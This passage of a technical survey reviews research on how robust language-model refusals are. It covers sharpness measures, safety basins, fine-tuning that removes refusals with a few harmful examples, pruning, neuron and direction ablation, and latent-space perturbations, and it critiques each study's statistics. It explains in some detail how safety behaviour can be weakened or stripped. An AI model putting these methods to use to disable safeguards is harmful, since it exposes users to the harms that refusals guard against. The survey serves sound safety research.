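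A more promising change would be to calculate the metric G from different prompts. G could measure how much a perturbation changes the model's responses to ordinary requests, while f is the refusal margin on harmful ones. FI would still not depend on the units of the weights, but the sizes of the weights' effects would no longer cancel. Suppose that two weights each lower the refusal margin at a rate of 5, and that the typical rate of change in log-probabilities on ordinary prompts is 0.5 for the first and 5 for the second. Their FI values would be (5/0.5)² = 100 and (5/5)² = 1. Changing the first weight could weaken refusal while leaving the model's other behaviour almost unchanged, and ordinary tests would miss this kind of brittleness. Dai and colleagues did not test such a version.

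## Measuring sharpness and the size of the safe region

Unlike FI, sharpness depends directly on the size of a weight's effect. Sharpness is how quickly a loss rises when the weights move, and flatness is its opposite. Researchers first studied it to explain why some trained networks do better than others on new data, an idea that *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) traces back to 1994. The same measures apply to refusal if the loss is computed on harmful requests that the model should refuse. One can then measure how steeply that loss rises, or how far the weights can move before the model stops refusing.

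### Four measures of sharpness

Two measures come from the Hessian. Its largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most, and its trace (the sum of its diagonal entries) is the total curvature over all directions. The other two measures are the largest rise in loss when the weights move within a radius r, and the average rise when random noise is added to them.

In the five-point regression, raising the line by δ adds 5δ² to the loss and tilting it about its centre adds 50δ², so the two curvatures are 10 and 100.

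| Measure | Near a minimum | Five-point regression |
|---|---|---|
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | λ | 100 |
| Hessian trace | tr(H) | 110 |
| Worst rise within radius r | ½ r² λ | 0.5 for r = 0.1 |
| Average rise under noise of typical length r | ½ r² tr(H) / d | 0.275 for r = 0.1 |

The worst small change to a model's weights raises the loss d·λ/tr(H) times as much as a random change of the same length does on average, where d is the number of parameters and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian, H. With two parameters this ratio is less than two, but in a large network it can be enormous. If a model has a billion weights but its loss curves in only a thousand directions, equally in each, the ratio is a million.

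Away from a minimum, the slope matters more than the curvature, and the largest rise in loss within a small radius r is about r‖g‖, where g is the gradient. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a training method that tries to keep the worst nearby loss low. *Bi-LoRA* (2025) describes the usual shortcut, which is to move the weights a distance r up the gradient, compute a new gradient there, and use it to update the original weights. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (Fan, Jia and colleagues, 2025) shows that for small r this is roughly the same as adding r‖g‖ to the loss.

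### The rescaling problem

In 2017, Laurent Dinh and colleagues objected that rescaling a network's layers distorts comparisons of sharpness, as it does comparisons of gradients. One example is a network that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, with the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)². The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same output for every input, but the largest Hessian eigenvalue, a raw measure of sharpness, is 4 for the first pair and about 200 for the second.

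Adaptive measures address the objection by measuring each change to a weight as a fraction of the weight's size. In the example, multiplying every Hessian entry by the two weights it refers to makes the largest eigenvalue 4 for both pairs. SNIP removes the units of a weight in the same way. ASAM is the version of SAM that uses this idea, and *Beyond Magic Words* (2025) lists it as the scale-invariant variant.

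A coarser fix is to scale the perturbation layer by layer, so that a layer with weights ten times as large gets a perturbation ten times as long. This is enough for the example above, where each layer has only one weight, and for any network in which rescaling affects whole layers.

### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, used layer scaling to map how refusals change as a model's weights move. They drew a random direction d and set its length in each layer i to match that layer's weights:

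d̂ᵢ = (dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖) · ‖θᵢ‖

They then tested the model with weights θ + αd̂ for a range of α values. At α = 0.1, the weights in each layer have moved by 10% of their norm. They measured the ASR on the first 80 AdvBench requests, counting a response as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a list of refusal phrases.

Peng and colleagues mapped four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, one each from the LLaMA2, LLaMA3, Mistral and Vicuna families. In all four, the ASR stayed about as low as in the original model for some distance in each direction, then rose almost in a single step. They named the flat region the safety basin. They found it again with a second set of harmful requests and with a language model as the judge. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA2 had a wider basin than the 7-billion-parameter version.

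The phrase check can miscount both refusals and successful attacks. The unaligned LLaMA2 sometimes repeated the safety instructions in its prompt, which the check counted as a refusal. At α = 0.5 the chat model wrote strings of unrelated words, which count as successful attacks because they contain no refusal phrase. This incoherence doesn't explain the whole step, though, since the text stayed fluent up to about α = 0.4. Along one perturbation direction, LLaMA2 at α = −0.25 solved a simple arithmetic problem correctly and complied with a harmful request. At α = +0.25 it refused the request but could no longer parse the arithmetic problem.

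### VISAGE and its fine-tuning test

Peng and colleagues summarise the map in one number, VISAGE. For a single random direction it is

VISAGE = E[S_max − S(α)], for S(α) < S_max

where S is the ASR, S_max is 100, and E is the average over α between −0.5 and 0.5. A higher score means a safer neighbourhood. They average the result over three random directions, because adding more, up to eight, hardly changed it.

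Read literally, the condition on the right leaves out every copy of the model that fails on all requests, so the score can miss differences in the basin's width. For example, a model that refuses everything up to α = 0.25 on either side and nothing beyond would score 100, and so would a model with a basin half as wide. Without the condition, they would score 50 and 25. Peng and colleagues do describe VISAGE as an average depth, and they suggest measuring width separately in future work.

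"Navigating the Safety Landscape" proposed VISAGE as a way to predict how well a model's safety survives fine-tuning. To test this, two models were fine-tuned on small sets of harmful examples, and their attack success rate (ASR) was measured on all 520 AdvBench requests.

| | LLaMA2-7B-chat | Vicuna-7B-v1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| VISAGE | 85.32 | 73.26 |
| ASR before fine-tuning | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| ASR after 10 harmful examples | 85.2% | 89.2% |
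| ASR after 50 | 90.2% | 94.0% |
| ASR after 100 | 95.4% | 96.7% |

The model with the higher VISAGE had the lower ASR each time. But with only two models, chance alone would give the right order half the time, and ranking them by ASR before fine-tuning gave the same order. Ten examples were enough to break both models, and after 100 examples their ASRs differed by 1.3 points. On the 80-request set, both reached 100%. Mixing 100 safe examples with the 100 harmful ones did protect the models; Peng and colleagues then measured an ASR of 0.2% for LLaMA2 and 1.3% for Vicuna.

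The score is also uncertain. Elsewhere in the same paper, Vicuna-7B-v1.5 has a VISAGE of 77.37 with its default system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts before the user's message. This narrows the gap between it and LLaMA2 from 12 points to 8.

### System prompts and jailbreaks in the basin

Changing the system prompt can move VISAGE further than changing the model:

| Model | Default prompt | LLaMA2's prompt | Role-play prompt | No prompt |
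|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 | 85.32 | 85.32 | 86.56 | 80.68 |
| LLaMA3 | – | 90.40 | 78.40 | 81.10 |
| Mistral v0.1 | 74.11 | 85.66 | 52.65 | 20.78 |
| Mistral v0.2 | 82.04 | 73.69 | 75.54 | 64.90 |
| Vicuna v1.3 | 82.03 | 80.18 | 77.13 | 56.13 |
| Vicuna v1.5 | 77.37 | 81.62 | 81.61 | 73.56 |

Removing the system prompt lowered the older Mistral model's VISAGE score from 74.11 to 20.78 without changing its weights, so the score depends on the prompt as well as the model. Mistral v0.2 and Vicuna v1.3 scored lower with LLaMA2's prompt, which tells the model to avoid harmful content, than with their default prompts. They are exceptions to Peng and colleagues' conclusion that LLaMA2's prompt makes every model safer.

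Peng and colleagues also mapped the basin with jailbreak prompts from JailbreakBench, a public collection. Only six of its prompts had worked against LLaMA2, and four of those worked again in their test, for an ASR of 67%. Small random changes to the weights often stopped these prompts from working, and Vicuna showed the same pattern. This makes sense if the prompts had been tuned to one exact set of weights. With only six prompts, however, each one changes the ASR by 17 percentage points. Peng and colleagues note that adding noise to the weights before each response would be a naive defence, because an attacker could look for prompts that work on several noisy copies at once.

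### Random directions, worst directions and fine-tuning

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, extended the mapping to mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Nearly all random directions gave the same curve, which they call the most-case landscape, and it had a basin for every ability. For Qwen2.5-7B, the coding score stayed between 0.86 and 0.89 up to noise of 0.002 per weight, fell to 0.45 at 0.005 and was zero at 0.006.

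Larger models had wider basins. The curve for the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 was smooth, with no clear basin, while the 32-billion model's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion model's. Safety basins differed between families. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, refusals withstood about as much noise as general knowledge did, but in Mistral they withstood much less. Chen and colleagues add noise of equal size to every weight, without scaling it by layer, so the rescaling objection applies to comparisons between families.

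Peng and colleagues found that abilities decline gradually, and took the basin to be specific to safety. Chen and colleagues attribute the disagreement to how answers are scored. When they scored Qwen2.5-7B by the probability it assigned to answers, the curve was smooth, and the basin appeared only when they marked each finished answer right or wrong.

Yes/no verdicts tend to produce such a step even if the refusal margin is falling steadily. Chen and colleagues argue that the basin is more than a threshold effect, because noisy copies of Qwen refused the same request in different words, even though each always chose its most likely next token. The different wording shows that the noise was large enough to change the text, but not that the refusal margin stayed the same. Plotting the margin along with the verdict would show how close a model is to the edge.

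In the worst-case landscape, however, where Chen and colleagues used gradients to search for the direction that damages a model fastest, every ability they tested collapsed at the smallest step they plotted, in every model.

Fine-tuning directions lie between the two extremes. Chen and colleagues took the differences between Qwen2.5-7B and three fine-tuned versions of it, and scaled each to the size of the random noise. The landscape looked like the most-case one in the direction of an official long-context version. The basin was narrower towards a version trained on Alpaca, a set of general instructions. Safety collapsed quickly towards a version trained for ten steps on harmful requests, while the other abilities survived.

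They found a similar split with code that contained hidden security flaws. Training on such code can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Qwen's safety basin was much narrower in the direction of that training than in the direction of training on secure code, but its basin for general knowledge was about as wide in both, so a model can evidently leave one basin while staying inside another.

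### A guarantee from random noise

Chen and colleagues also derive a guarantee that covers every direction, including the worst. It applies to a smoothed model, which adds fresh random noise to its weights before responding. If p is the smoothed model's safety score (its average share of safe responses), σ is the noise per weight and Δ is the length of any later change to the weights, then

new score ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Δ/σ)

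where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

The noise forms a cloud around the model's weights. If p = 0.9, then 10% of the cloud is unsafe. In the worst case, all the unsafe weight settings lie beyond a flat boundary, and the weights move straight towards it. Along that direction, the cloud is a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, so a boundary that cuts off 10% of it is 1.28σ from the centre. Moving the centre σ towards the boundary leaves it 0.28σ away, and the safe share falls to Φ(0.28) = 0.61.

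For Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues report a smoothed safety of at least 0.9 at σ = 0.003. (An appendix gives σ as 0.03, but the model's coding score is already zero at 0.006, so 0.003 is more plausible.) Smoothed safety is then guaranteed to be at least 0.61 after a change of length 0.003, and at least 0.5 after a change of length 0.0038.

The noise itself is far longer, with a typical length of 0.003 × √7,600,000,000, or about 260, across the model's 7.6 billion weights. The model can tolerate a random change of that length because the noise is spread over billions of directions, with only about 0.003 in any one of them. The guarantee must also cover a change whose whole length lies in a single bad direction.

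Chen and colleagues measured the length of several real changes:

| Change to Qwen2.5-7B | Length |
|---|---|
| Guarantee falls to 0.5 | 0.0038 |
| Fine-tuning on harmful requests from AdvBench | 0.071 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, lower learning rate | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, higher learning rate | 3.14 |
| Returning to the base model | 26 |
| Official long-context version | 152 |
| Random noise of 0.003 per weight | about 260 |

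Even the shortest fine-tuning update is almost 19 times as long as a guarantee of 0.5 allows, and at the update's length the formula guarantees practically nothing. Starting with a safer model hardly helps, because a smoothed safety of 0.999999 would extend the allowed distance only to 0.014. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary fine-tuning falls outside the guaranteed region, which they call a loose lower bound. They list the region's size as 0.01, a seventh of the shortest update's length.

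They also conjecture that benign fine-tuning is no more harmful than random noise, so a model should keep its abilities as long as it stays inside the basin. But distance alone can't be the test, because by that measure undoing the entire alignment would count as staying inside the safety basin. The base model, from before alignment training, is only 26 away from the aligned one, a tenth of the distance that random noise covers.

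### Keeping fine-tuning inside the basin

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, use direction as well as length. They subtract an unaligned model's weights from those of its aligned version and call the difference the alignment direction. They then measured how far each model could move before it became unsafe, in this direction and in the direction of harmful fine-tuning:

| Model | Alignment direction | Harmful direction | Ratio |
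|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

Yang and colleagues call the region a narrow safety basin, long in one direction and thin in the other. Their training method, AsFT, adds a penalty to the fine-tuning loss:

λ‖C⊥ΔW‖²

ΔW is the change in weights, C⊥ removes the part of ΔW that lies along the alignment direction, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

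In a test of AsFT, Llama-2 was fine-tuned to sort news stories by topic, with between 0% and 20% harmful examples mixed in. On average, 4.1% of the AsFT models' responses to harmful requests were unsafe, compared with 21.5% after ordinary fine-tuning and 6.8% for Safe LoRA, the best competing method. Accuracy on the news task was 83.8% with AsFT, 83.3% with ordinary fine-tuning and 81.0% with Safe LoRA.

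It is less clear that the alignment direction is responsible for this. Yang and colleagues point out that harmful updates are almost perpendicular to it, but if it is a single line in a space of billions of dimensions, so is almost every other update. In that case, penalising perpendicular movement mostly keeps updates short. As a check, they penalised movement along the alignment direction instead, and harmful responses remained frequent. The same result would be expected if the original penalty worked by limiting length, because blocking one direction out of billions barely restricts an update. Testing a plain penalty on length would help to settle the matter.

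### Sharpness-aware training for safety

If flatness protects a behaviour, training a model to be flat should make the behaviour harder to remove. Fan and colleagues tested this on unlearning, which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. They trained Zephyr-7B to unlearn hazardous biology, with and without SAM, then briefly fine-tuned each version on some of the removed material. They scored the models by the share of multiple-choice biology questions they got wrong, so a higher score means better unlearning.

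| Unlearning method | Before relearning | After 20 examples | After 40 | After 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| With SAM | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| With random noise in the weights | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| With averaging of weights over training | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

SAM preserved the unlearning best, but most of the benefit was still gone after 60 examples. It also slightly reduced general knowledge, lowering the MMLU score from 0.44 to 0.42. SAM gave little protection at a radius of 0.001 and interfered with the unlearning at 0.1.

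*Antibody* (2026) applies a related idea to refusal. During alignment, it keeps the loss on harmful answers high and flat. A flat loss has a small gradient, so harmful examples in a later fine-tuning set should change the weights less.

Chen and colleagues tried flattening during pretraining. They trained 127-million-parameter models by several methods, including one that adds random noise to the weights at every step. They measured each model's loss on its original kind of text, either with noise in the weights or after fine-tuning on other web text. These are the losses at the largest noise level and the longest fine-tuning distance they tried. All the models started with losses between 3.05 and 3.11.

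| Pretraining method | Loss with noise | Loss after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (AdamW) | 7.41 | 8.53 |
| SAM, larger radius | 5.01 | 8.26 |
| Noise in activations, lower level | 4.97 | 10.42 |
| Noise in weights | 3.52 | 6.69 |

Noise in the weights gave the best result in both columns. The third row contradicts the claim by Chen and colleagues that resistance to noise corresponds strictly to resistance to fine-tuning. That model withstood noise much better than the standard one but forgot more in fine-tuning, and the same happened when they fine-tuned it on mathematics and on code. None of these small models had any refusal behaviour to begin with, so the experiment tests only general language ability.

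Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, tested refusal more directly. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on harmless Alpaca examples using ordinary training of all the weights, the same training with ASAM, and LoRA. They repeated the test on versions with extra safety training. The table gives the ASR on HEx-PHI, a benchmark of harmful requests, after fine-tuning on 100 and 5,000 examples.

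| Model | Ordinary, 100 / 5,000 | ASAM, 100 / 5,000 | LoRA, 100 / 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 75.4% / 71.2% | 63.3% / 68.5% | 2.4% / 44.8% |
| Llama-3.1, 10,000 extra safety examples | 59.6% / 67.6% | 42.1% / 49.4% | 11.0% / 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 63.6% / 57.9% | 32.7% / 60.3% | 4.5% / 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 10,000 extra safety examples | 67.5% / 57.6% | 24.5% / 34.2% | 2.5% / 16.7% |

ASAM gave a lower ASR than ordinary training in 11 of the 12 comparisons, which include a third pair of models with 256 extra safety examples. LoRA, which isn't designed to find flat regions, gave a lower ASR than ASAM in all 12. One likely reason is that ASAM flattened the loss on the Alpaca examples, whereas Fan and colleagues flattened the loss on the behaviour they wanted to protect.

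The comparison isn't quite even because the three methods used different batch sizes and LoRA used a different learning rate. The training was also harsh. Ordinary fine-tuning on 5,000 examples removed far more than Llama's refusals, lowering its MMLU score from 69% to 28%, which is close to guessing.

Guo and colleagues also measured sharpness as the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix for refusals, computed separately for each part of the network. Extra safety training lowered it about a hundredfold in most layers. Yet these flatter models lost their refusals after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, with an ASR of up to 85.7%, so flatness before fine-tuning did not indicate that the behaviour would last.

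Confidence may explain much of the drop. The log-probability of refusing flattens as a model grows more confident, and the Fisher matrix contains squares of its slopes. Raising the probability of refusing from 0.9 to 0.99 makes those squares 100 times smaller, even if the weights affect the margin as strongly as before.

After fine-tuning on 100 examples, refusal sharpness rose 11.2-fold in one part of the final layer but kept falling in the middle layers. The equivalent rise for science questions was only 1.2-fold. Guo and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning disrupts the last step, where the model turns its recognition of a harmful request into a refusal. The loss of confidence could again account for part of the rise. A map of the whole landscape can miss such a local change. Bach and colleagues, for example, found that fine-tuning altered the shape of a Llama model's loss landscape by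 only 1.46% for harmful content, compared with 20.37% for general text.

A single measurement of sharpness is also a poor guide to where training will go next. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that fine-tuning can start in a direction that doesn't affect safety and still damage it later, because the curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends its path. If the path accelerates steadily into the sensitive directions, the distance moved along them grows with the square of training time. The damage grows with the square of that distance, and so with the fourth power of time, which means that doubling the training time would do 16 times the damage. This law can only describe the early stages, since no ASR can exceed 100%. In Guo and colleagues' test, the ASR of the original Llama-3.1 had reached 75.4% after 100 examples and was slightly lower after 5,000.

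## Testing how few components a refusal depends on

A refusal can persist through small changes to all of a model's weights and still depend on a small part of the network. To test for this dependence, researchers remove one part, rerun the same prompts and see what changes. This is the closest counterpart to case deletion for a network, and it needs no retraining.

The part removed may be a single weight, or a neuron, which computes one number and passes it to the next stage. It may also be a direction, a fixed pattern across a layer's activations that is stronger for some prompts than for others. The result is informative only if the model keeps its other abilities, because removing enough of any network stops it from doing anything useful.

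### Removing weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this kind in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They searched the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama2-chat for weights that mattered for refusals but not for ordinary instructions. They estimated each weight's importance with SNIP, which approximates the effect of setting that weight to zero.

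Removing less than 3% of the 7-billion-parameter model's weights raised its ASR from zero to over 90%. Its average accuracy on six tests of general ability fell from 58% but stayed above 50%. Guessing would score about 37.5%, so the model could have lost as much as two-fifths of its advantage over guessing.

A second version of the test split each weight matrix into simple components, called ranks, and removed fewer than 100 of the 4,096 (about 2.5%). In one case, accuracy stayed at 58%, while the attack success rate reached 71% on plain requests and 97% on requests with adversarial text added. This result is cleaner than the first version's because general ability hardly changed.

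Wei and colleagues proposed using this sparsity to measure brittleness, reasoning that a model whose refusals depend on fewer parts is easier to break. They tested only two models from one family, so they could not check whether sparser models fail more often. They also counted any response without a refusal phrase as a successful attack.

Another experiment by Wei and colleagues makes the proposal less convincing. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on harmless examples while freezing the weights that mattered most for safety. With 50 examples, the attack success rate was 91% with nothing frozen and 85% with 67% of all weights frozen. Freezing helped more with ten examples, lowering the rate from 53% to 23%. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safety mechanism. If so, the number of weights in that mechanism is a poor guide to how well refusals will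 survive further training.

### Fifty neurons and the wording of a refusal

Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, searched for important neurons in 13 models, and applied their method to eight behaviours. The method runs each prompt twice, once as written and once with a change that should disturb the behaviour. Each neuron n then gets a score:

Iₙ = cₙ · Δaₙ

Δaₙ is the change in the neuron's activity between the two runs, and cₙ is how strongly its output pushes the refusal margin up or down. The margin is defined as the average logit of some refusal words minus that of some compliant words. Like Cook's distance, the score is a product, so a neuron ranks low if either factor is near zero. The ranking takes two passes through the network per prompt and no gradients. Testing whether the top neurons matter takes about 150 more passes.

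In Qwen3-4B, which has 350,208 neurons of this kind, removing the top 50 lowered the margin by 57% on 200 harmful requests not used in the search. Removing 50 random neurons changed it by 0.2%. Removing the top ten lowered it by only 1.8%, and removing the top 200 lowered it by 71%.

A smaller margin doesn't always mean that the model helps with crimes, so Liu and colleagues also sorted the responses to 520 AdvBench requests. The form of the response changed in 80% of cases. In 296 of them, the model no longer said it was unable to assist but warned that the act was illegal and unethical. Another 96 responses were unclear, and some of these began the requested article or story before changing course. Only three complied, all with disclaimers. Even if every unclear response counts as a failure, the model failed on 99 requests, or 19%.

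On this evidence, the 50 neurons mostly control how Qwen3-4B words a refusal. The warnings, which Liu and colleagues think come from pretraining, survived the removal of 500 neurons. A search for refusal phrases, like the one Wei and colleagues used, could easily count such warnings as compliance.

The same paper also reports a result that seems to contradict this near-zero rate. On the 16 prompts used to find the neurons, removing the same 50 turned 12 of 14 refusals into compliance. At the larger test's rate, one would expect about 0.1. The most likely explanation is that the smaller test defined compliance more loosely and counted a warning without the refusal phrase. The larger test is better evidence because it put warnings in a separate category. But an appendix reports compliance on up to 15 of 16 prompts after removing other sets of neurons, so the near-zero rate may not hold for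 every set.

Unit 42, the research group at the security company where the three work, published a summary that leaves out the three-in-520 result. The summary describes refusal as a "thin template layer" that someone with access to the network's internals could disable. The paper describes much more robust safety behaviour beneath that thin template, which is considerably more reassuring.

Removing the top neurons affected two of the eight behaviours, refusal and resistance to sycophancy (the tendency to agree with a user's false claims). For the other six, such as the choice of language or factual recall, the method found neurons that reacted strongly, but removing them had no effect.

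The sycophancy tests also show why researchers should check a wide range of other abilities. Removing 20 neurons stopped Qwen3.5-2B from abandoning its correct answers when users disputed them, which it had done on 11 of 30 questions. But removing ten of these neurons also stopped it from correcting false claims in prompts, which it had done 51.5% of the time.

Removing 50 neurons lowered the refusal margin by 61% in Qwen3-4B and 39% in Llama-3.2-3B, but had no effect in Gemma-2-9B. Liu and colleagues try to predict these differences with the FFN/Skip ratio, which compares the last layer's contribution to the margin with the signal arriving from earlier layers. The ratio accounted for 81% of the variation across the 13 models, and Unit 42 suggests it as a fragility score.

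An appendix gives the ratio and the share of margin lost for six Qwen and Llama models. Among these, the ratio accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in margin lost. For example, Qwen2.5-14B has a ratio of 0.23 and lost 58% of its margin, while Llama-3.2-3B has a ratio of 0.62 and lost 34%. Nobody has shown that the score, which predicts the effect of removing neurons, also predicts jailbreaks.

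The number of neurons needed also depends on the search method. In Llama-3.1-8B, 50 neurons chosen with gradients lowered the margin by 43%, compared with 30% for neurons chosen by perturbation probing. Liu and colleagues also cite a study in which removing one unit of an attention layer raised the attack success rate on a Llama-2 model from 4% to 64%. The smallest set found so far is therefore only an upper limit on the number needed, and a failed search doesn't show that no small set exists.

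### Skin-Deep and the Geometric Fragility Score

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SKIN-DEEP*, try to measure fragility without removing anything. They studied 21 aligned models, using different subsets for different tests, and compared each model's activations with those of its base version on 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. In each layer they find the direction along which activations vary much more in the aligned model than in the base model. They then compute

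GFS = Σ (ℓ/L) · |d| · (1 − |c|)

where the sum runs over the layers ℓ = 1 to L. GFS is the Geometric Fragility Score. The separation d is the gap between the average harmful and harmless prompt along the direction, in standard deviations. The cosine c is 1 or −1 if the direction coincides with a refusal direction already known from earlier work, and zero if the two are at right angles. A high score means that the model separates harmful from harmless prompts strongly, in late layers, and along something other than the known refusal direction.

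The layer weights ℓ/L add up to (L + 1)/2, so a deeper model gets a higher score even if its layers look the same. The total is 16.5 for 32 layers and 32.5 for 64. The last column below divides each score by this total.

| Model | Layers | GFS | GFS ÷ total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nous-Hermes-2-Mistral-7B | 32 | 2.333 | 0.141 |
| Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 32 | 2.285 | 0.138 |
| Zephyr-7B-β | 32 | 2.185 | 0.132 |
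| Notus-7B-v1 | 32 | 2.126 | 0.129 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 48 | 1.899 | 0.078 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 1.868 | 0.129 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 28 | 1.670 | 0.115 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 1.597 | 0.097 |
| Orpo-Llama-3-8B | 32 | 1.557 | 0.094 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 64 | 1.484 | 0.046 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 32 | 1.469 | 0.089 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 36 | 1.468 | 0.079 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 1.315 | 0.061 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 32 | 1.279 | 0.078 |
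| Yi-1.5-9B-Chat | 48 | 0.962 | 0.039 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 40 | 0.160 | 0.008 |

The adjustment moves Qwen-2.5-14B from fifth place to about eleventh, but the top four models keep the top four places. Their developers trained all four with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers. Three of the four are also versions of Mistral-7B, so the ranking can't show that DPO makes models fragile.

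Lee and colleagues checked whether such directions affect behaviour by removing one at a time from a single layer in six models and sending each model 100 harmful requests. They tried three candidate directions per model and a random one for comparison. The table shows the percentage of requests refused.

| Model | Intact | Most damaging candidate removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
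| Llama-3.1-8B | 14 | 2 | 14 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 86 | 68 | 86 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 31 | 8 | 28 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 22 | 6 | 21 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 96 | 92 | 96 |

The drop was statistically detectable in the first four models, but three of them refused less than a third of the requests to begin with. Qwen, the only one of the four that usually refused, still refused 68% of the time after the drop. The low starting rate for Llama-3.1-8B is odd, because Bach and colleagues measured an ASR of only 3.2% for that model on similar requests. The two studies probably formatted or judged the prompts differently. The most damaging direction varied from model to model, and the one used in the GFS had a detectable effect only in Mistral-7B-v0.2.

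The last check was fine-tuning on up to 200 harmless examples. Five of the seven models tested were safe at the start, and Gemma-2-9B had the lowest GFS of the five, with or without the adjustment for depth. After 200 examples, Gemma complied with 68% of harmful requests on average over three runs, while the other four complied with all of them.

This is weak support for the score. Gemma also complied with every request after 10, 25, 50, 100 and 150 examples, so the difference appeared only with the largest set of examples. With five models, the most resistant one would have the lowest score by chance a fifth of the time. The results for the smallest set support the score slightly better, since five examples raised compliance to 80% in Tulu, which had the highest GFS of the five, but left the other four at 4% or less.

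### Noise in the activations

Another test is to disturb a whole layer instead of removing a component. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, adding noise to one layer at a time in 12 open models as they responded to 100 harmful requests. The table shows the share of requests that led to an unsafe response in two aligned models. In the second and fourth columns, a request counts if it led to an unsafe response with noise in at least one layer.

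| Model | Random noise, worst layer | Random noise, any layer | Gradient-based shift, worst layer | Gradient-based shift, any layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 45% | 89% | 74% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41% | 96% | 82% | 99% |

Without noise, both models almost always refused. The any-layer figures exaggerate the weakness in the same way that repeated tries do. If each of Qwen's 28 layers had an independent 8% failure rate, the any-layer figure would be about 90%.

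Gu and colleagues rescale the noise to have the same mean and standard deviation as the layer's activations. This makes the noise vector as long as the activation vector, although they call the perturbations small. If the mean is near zero, adding the noise turns the activations by about 45 degrees. The experiment therefore shows that refusals often fail under large random disturbances and that directions chosen with gradients do more damage, but it doesn't show that a slight random shift is enough to make a refusal fail.

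There is some evidence that activations resist small shifts. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) maps regions in Llama 3 8B where they do, similar to the safety basins in weight space. It also reports that one fairly strong shift, at the first token of the response, moved the model from the compliance basin to the refusal basin and made it refuse a harmless request.

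Training can make refusals more resistant to noise, but the gain varies between models. When Gu and colleagues fine-tuned models with noise in their most sensitive layers, the worst-layer rate on held-out cases fell from 36% to 13% for Qwen but only from 35% to 30% for Llama. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) measures vulnerability by how unlikely a refusal becomes over a set of such shifts. A model trained on refusals without shifts fitted its training data best, but was much more vulnerable by this measure than models trained with a varied set of shifts.

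### Backup components

Components that do the same job can mask one another's importance, as near-identical data points do. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measured this in GPT-2 small, an early language model, on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. Removing the main components lowered the margin for the correct name only from 2.57 to 2.29, because backup components roughly tripled their contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Someone who saw only the margin would conclude that the main components hardly mattered.

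Repeating the search can catch backup neurons that were inactive while the main ones worked. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) searches for safety neurons in models that accept both images and text. It runs up to three rounds, silencing the neurons found so far before each new round. Removing neurons together can also reveal interactions. In Liu and colleagues' sycophancy test, removing either of two neurons alone changed the model's answer on one or two prompts, but removing both changed it on five.

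How a component is removed also matters. If a neuron's activity is normally far from zero, setting it to zero disturbs the model more than setting it to its average value. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats the size of this disturbance as a dose and questions whether some apparent cases of self-repair are real. Counts of critical components are therefore hard to compare between studies that remove them differently.

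Real backups should make refusal more robust, and Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, tried to create them. They first found that removing a single direction broke refusal in four ordinary models. They then trained models in ten rounds, and in each round the model had to learn to refuse without any of the refusal directions found so far.

In the resulting version of Llama3-8B, removing all ten directions raised the ASR from 0% to only 1%. A comparison version, trained with only the latest direction removed in each round, also learned several directions that could each trigger a refusal, but removing more and more of them raised its ASR to 97%. Finding many refusal directions in a model therefore doesn't prove that it will still refuse when some of them are removed.

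### Concentration and reachability

Someone who can edit the network can easily break a refusal that depends on few components, but there may be no prompt that switches those components off. Whether relying on few components makes a model vulnerable to jailbreaks depends on which internal changes prompts can produce.

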